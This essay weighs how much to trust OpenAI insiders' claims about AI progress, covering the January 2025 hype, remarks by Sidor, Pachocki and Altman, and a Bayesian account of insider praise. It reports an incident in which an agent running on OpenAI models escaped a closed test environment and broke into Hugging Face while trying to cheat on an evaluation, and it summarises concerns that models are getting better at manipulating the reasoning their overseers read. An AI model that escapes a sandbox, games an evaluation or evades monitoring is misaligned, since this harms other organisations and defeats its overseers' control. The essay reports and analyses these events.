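Longer tasks also take longer to test. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* describes how OpenAI's olympiad team had this problem when its models went from thinking for seconds to thinking for hours. A test of 15-week projects would require timing skilled people for 15 weeks on each one, and by the time they finished, the horizon would have doubled again at METR's current rate.

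## How his statements compare with his colleagues' and how outsiders read them

OpenAI's staff disagree so much about AI progress that their public remarks are hard to treat as early news about AGI, even though they see new models before most outsiders can test them. Since January 2025 they have variously hinted at superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person), complained about such hints, called progress amazing or slow, and asked the whole industry to slow down.

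### The hype of January 2025

Shortly after OpenAI announced o3, Altman claimed on his blog that the company now knew how to build AGI as the term is usually understood. That same month, OpenAI researcher Stephen McAleer posted that he missed doing AI research "back when we didn't know how to create superintelligence", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Altman tells followers to "chill and cut expectations 100x"* (2025).

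Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI who doesn't work at OpenAI, offered an explanation for the excitement. When a reasoning model solves a hard problem after a long search, the company can cut out the dead ends and train the next model on what remains. The next model reaches that answer quickly and can spend its search on something harder. On this view, the main purpose of o1 was to produce training data for o3, and staff who had watched the scores climb might feel that AI was about to start improving itself. As with RL generally, this should work best where a computer can check the answers. Branwen later added that he didn't believe OpenAI had built AGI or was about to, and that he was only trying to work out what its staff thought.

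That qualification got lost. *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Branwen's comment fuelled rumours that OpenAI had already built AGI in secret. Anonymous accounts on X claimed that a new model had frightened the company's researchers and that superintelligence was weeks away. On Friday 17 January, Noam Brown complained of "lots of vague AI hype" and said plenty of research problems remained unsolved. That Sunday, according to Fortune (2025), Axios reported that several OpenAI staff had told friends they were "jazzed and spooked" by recent progress. On Monday, Altman wrote that OpenAI had not built AGI and would not deploy it the next month, and told his followers to cut their expectations a hundredfold.

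Ruthenis, the commenter who compared language models to Cyc, tried to trace who had started it. He found no employee who had joined in under a real name, and concluded that the supposed insiders were attention-seekers or part of an OpenAI publicity campaign. He leaned slightly towards a campaign, but his evidence was mostly suspicious timing and Axios's partnership with the company. Contrary to his finding, McAleer did join in under his real name, but his post reads like a joke and describes no particular result, and the most alarming claims came from people nobody could identify.

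OpenAI staff probably knew that a hint could spread widely. TechSpot reported that Calvin French-Owen, who worked at OpenAI until June 2025, described the company as obsessed with X.

### Where Sidor's remarks fit

By the time Sidor appeared on the OpenAI Podcast in August, the public mood had reversed, and after the disappointment over GPT-5 people were complaining that progress had stalled. In the episode, *AGI progress, surprising breakthroughs, and the road ahead*, he said the podcast was a chance to give "a little bit more of an inside perspective" and that the progress had astounded him.

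His examples, however, were nearly all public. He discussed the early language models, GPT-4, ChatGPT's deep research feature, and programming contests. He also admitted that ChatGPT had at first struck him as perhaps a slightly better Google. A listener could check most of this without trusting him, and unlike McAleer, he didn't hint at a secret result in that passage. The argument over what insiders know therefore matters less for Sidor's case than for some of his colleagues' claims.

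His temperament matters more. In *Jakub Pachocki and Szymon Sidor*, Pachocki praised his friend's "wonderful optimism" and said that often the hard part of solving a problem is believing that it can be solved. Sidor said Pachocki would usually walk around the office thinking, while he himself wanted to jump in and get data. Optimism helps someone who runs experiments, because a pessimist might never start the one that works, but it is less helpful in a forecaster, since Sidor would probably have felt just as hopeful about a problem that turned out to be intractable. When Mądry asked whether progress would speed up over the next few years, Pachocki, rather than Sidor, answered that he expected it would.

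### "Surprisingly slow"

Pachocki's optimism has come with more specific reservations. The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments* describes how he went from refusing even autocomplete to letting AI finish, in a weekend, experiments that used to take him a week of coding. He still didn't trust it to design complex systems.

At the launch of GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist told reporters that the last two years had been "surprisingly slow" (quoted in Natural 20, 2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been "surprisingly slow"* adds that he promised "extremely significant improvements in the medium term". Sidor had called the pace "absolutely amazing" midway through those two years.

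The two men were probably judging progress by different standards. Sidor was comparing AI in 2025 with a program from ten years earlier that couldn't understand "not bad". Pachocki didn't explain what he had expected, but after the RLSlow results of 2023 he may well have expected a great deal by 2026. Both used their remarks to argue that much more was coming, so whether a speaker calls progress fast or slow is weak evidence that a leap is coming.

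The promise was also convenient for OpenAI, which, according to Fortune (2026), was trying to counter a story that it had fallen behind Anthropic. At the same launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called GPT-5.5 a "new class of intelligence" but conceded that there were now so many releases that people probably struggled to tell them apart.

Even so, Pachocki's forecast has held up well, though it was too vague to score precisely. The Decoder noted in April that a growing number of researchers considered language models a dead end, and that prediction has done worse. A month later, an OpenAI model helped disprove Erdős's conjecture, and by October the company had posted its 722 mathematics manuscripts.

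### Altman's singularity

In July 2026 an agent running on two OpenAI models escaped from a closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It was trying to cheat on an internal evaluation. Days later, Altman said on the *Relentless* podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity."

Riemer and Peter (2026), writing for the University of Sydney, reject the claim in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*. They use the 1993 definition by the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, in which machines become more intelligent than people and begin to improve themselves so quickly that people can no longer predict or control what happens. They point out that a language model's internal settings are fixed when its training ends, so the models that attacked Hugging Face learned nothing from doing it, and making them smarter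 would take another training run.

This is right about a single model, but self-improvement can also happen across successive models. A model that never changes can still write code and run experiments for its successor, which is roughly what AI researchers mean by recursive self-improvement. Riemer and Peter accept that models do some of this work but reply that people start every round. OpenAI's own figures support them. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and that researchers handed over very little high-level planning. By Vinge's definition, Altman spoke too soon, but the human share of the work could still shrink a lot without any model changing its own settings.

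Riemer and Peter also argue that it makes no sense to ask whether AI has surpassed people, because human and machine intelligence are different things and can't be ranked on a single scale. Pachocki agrees that they aren't directly comparable, but he finds this alarming. In his view, AI only has to beat people at enough things, not everything, to become very useful or very dangerous.

Altman also used a looser definition than Vinge's. In 2025 he had described a "gentle" singularity that arrives gradually while daily life feels normal. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, observes that on this view people could treat every new ability as a sign that it has arrived. That makes the claim almost impossible to refute. Brian Jackson, a research director at the consultancy Info-Tech, offered a clearer test. He would want to see an AI set its own goals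 and sustain itself. The models in the Hugging Face attack were instead pursuing a task people had given them, and OpenAI could still shut them down.

### Pachocki's argument for slowing down

Altman called what was coming "hugely positive, awesome for the world". Six weeks later, in *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki wrote that the moment called for "extreme caution" and that he was worried nobody was prepared. They largely agree about how fast AI is progressing. Based on internal results, Pachocki strongly expects that the current pace could continue until AI systems drive much of their own development, with jumps in ability over the next few years at least as large as those since 2023.

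Pachocki worries about alignment, which means getting an AI to try to do the right thing by human standards. One method is to reward good behaviour during training. This can work very well on average, but a model may not apply the lesson in unfamiliar situations. In the Hugging Face attack, the agents obeyed a rule against manipulating people but still did other things that went against the spirit of their training. Another method relies on the examples of good conduct in the text a model learns from. Pachocki thinks later training on very hard goals can weaken the influence of those examples, because the model learns to use good-sounding reasoning to justify whatever gets the task done.

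OpenAI's main safeguard has been to read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. The company tries not to reward or punish that reasoning, so the model has no incentive to hide anything in it. Pachocki reports that this check is becoming less reliable, partly because models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. He concludes that no lab has solved these problems well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until the labs share safety standards, which outside auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce.

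He also gives the best argument he knows against slowing down: the world will need powerful AI to defend itself from other AI. Kahn finds this circular, since it answers dangerous AI with more powerful AI. The tension is real, but it depends partly on timing. Pachocki wants people to use the best existing models to secure critical systems now, and a pause in training would not prevent that. The conflict is much harder to resolve if one lab pauses and a less careful one doesn't.

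That problem also explains some of the essay's awkwardness. Pachocki says OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier, but he doesn't say speeding up is right for the whole field. Each lab may prefer that everyone slow down and still refuse to be the first to do so. Micah Carroll, who works at OpenAI on preparing for recursive self-improvement, welcomed voluntary slowdowns but wrote that it is hard to rely on every company to make them.

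Sidor appears in the essay only in its opening story, as the friend who stayed at the office with Pachocki that night in 2023. Searches found no statement by him from 2026 about risk or slowing down. The story suggests that he took the technology very seriously in 2023, but someone that serious could want to slow down or to build defences as fast as possible.

### How far to trust insiders

People who discount insiders' claims usually point to their incentives. Many insiders own shares in the company, most want to attract good colleagues and beat rivals, and they spend their days with people who share their outlook. Fortune (2025) reported in March that many researchers saw AI leaders' claims about AGI as marketing spin, and noted that such predictions help to justify enormous investments. In an essay quoted in Slashdot's *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for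 Power?*, James O'Sullivan, a lecturer at University College Cork, finds it suspicious that the loudest prophets of superintelligence are the people building it. Futurism's *Gary's Jawed* recounts that Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, went further and compared Altman's growing promises to those of Elizabeth Holmes, whose blood-testing company deceived its investors. That comparison is unfair when applied to products anyone can try, but it has more force for claims about models nobody outside the company has seen.

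These critics target executives, and none found in searches discusses Sidor by name. He doesn't have to raise billions of dollars, but after about eight years at OpenAI, he presumably had a lot of money and pride invested in the company when he gave the interviews.

A motive to exaggerate doesn't make a claim false, but it does make the claim weaker evidence. Bayes' rule shows by how much:

odds after = odds before × P(praise | strong results) / P(praise | weak results)

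Suppose, for illustration, that an insider would praise progress 90% of the time after seeing strong results and 60% of the time after seeing weak ones. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that the results were strong should raise that to 60% after hearing the praise. Praise from an outside tester who is just as likely to praise strong results, but praises weak ones only 20% of the time, would raise it to about 82%. Praise from three insiders with independent evidence would raise it to about 77%, but Sidor and Pachocki have the same employer, see many of the same results and have been talking to each other for years, so their agreement adds much less than a second independent witness would.

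Statements that don't suit the company are therefore more informative. Brown said during the January hype that many problems remained unsolved, Pachocki admitted that he wouldn't let AI design a complex system, and OpenAI predicted in November 2025 that 2026 would bring "very small discoveries". A promoter would have had little reason to say any of this. OpenAI's forecast makes the company look honest, but it also weakens the case for listening to insiders, because OpenAI failed to foresee what its own model would do six months later.

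Insiders have also overstated OpenAI's progress. The Decoder's *2026 will be for science what 2025 was for software engineering* reports that OpenAI executives had to delete posts falsely claiming that GPT-5 had solved open mathematics problems. Within months, though, some claims of this kind proved to have substance. The January 2025 rumours were even less accurate. Superintelligence did not arrive in weeks, and Branwen's suggestion that o4 or o5 might be able to automate AI research was also premature. Twenty months later, OpenAI claimed only to have an AI research intern that works under human direction. The optimists were right that reasoning models would keep improving quickly, but an outsider could have predicted that by extending the public trend.

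Warnings are harder to judge than boasts because critics can dismiss them as advertising too. A company's sacrifices are better evidence than its statements. The Rundown AI notes that on 26 August 2026 OpenAI reported pausing its reinforcement-learning training and that its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold. Unlike publishing a blog post, a delay like that sets a company back against its rivals. But OpenAI had just seen its own agents attack another company, so it had reasons to stop that had nothing to do with principle. It released GPT-6 Astra about a week later, and The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* points out that Pachocki's essay followed three days after that.
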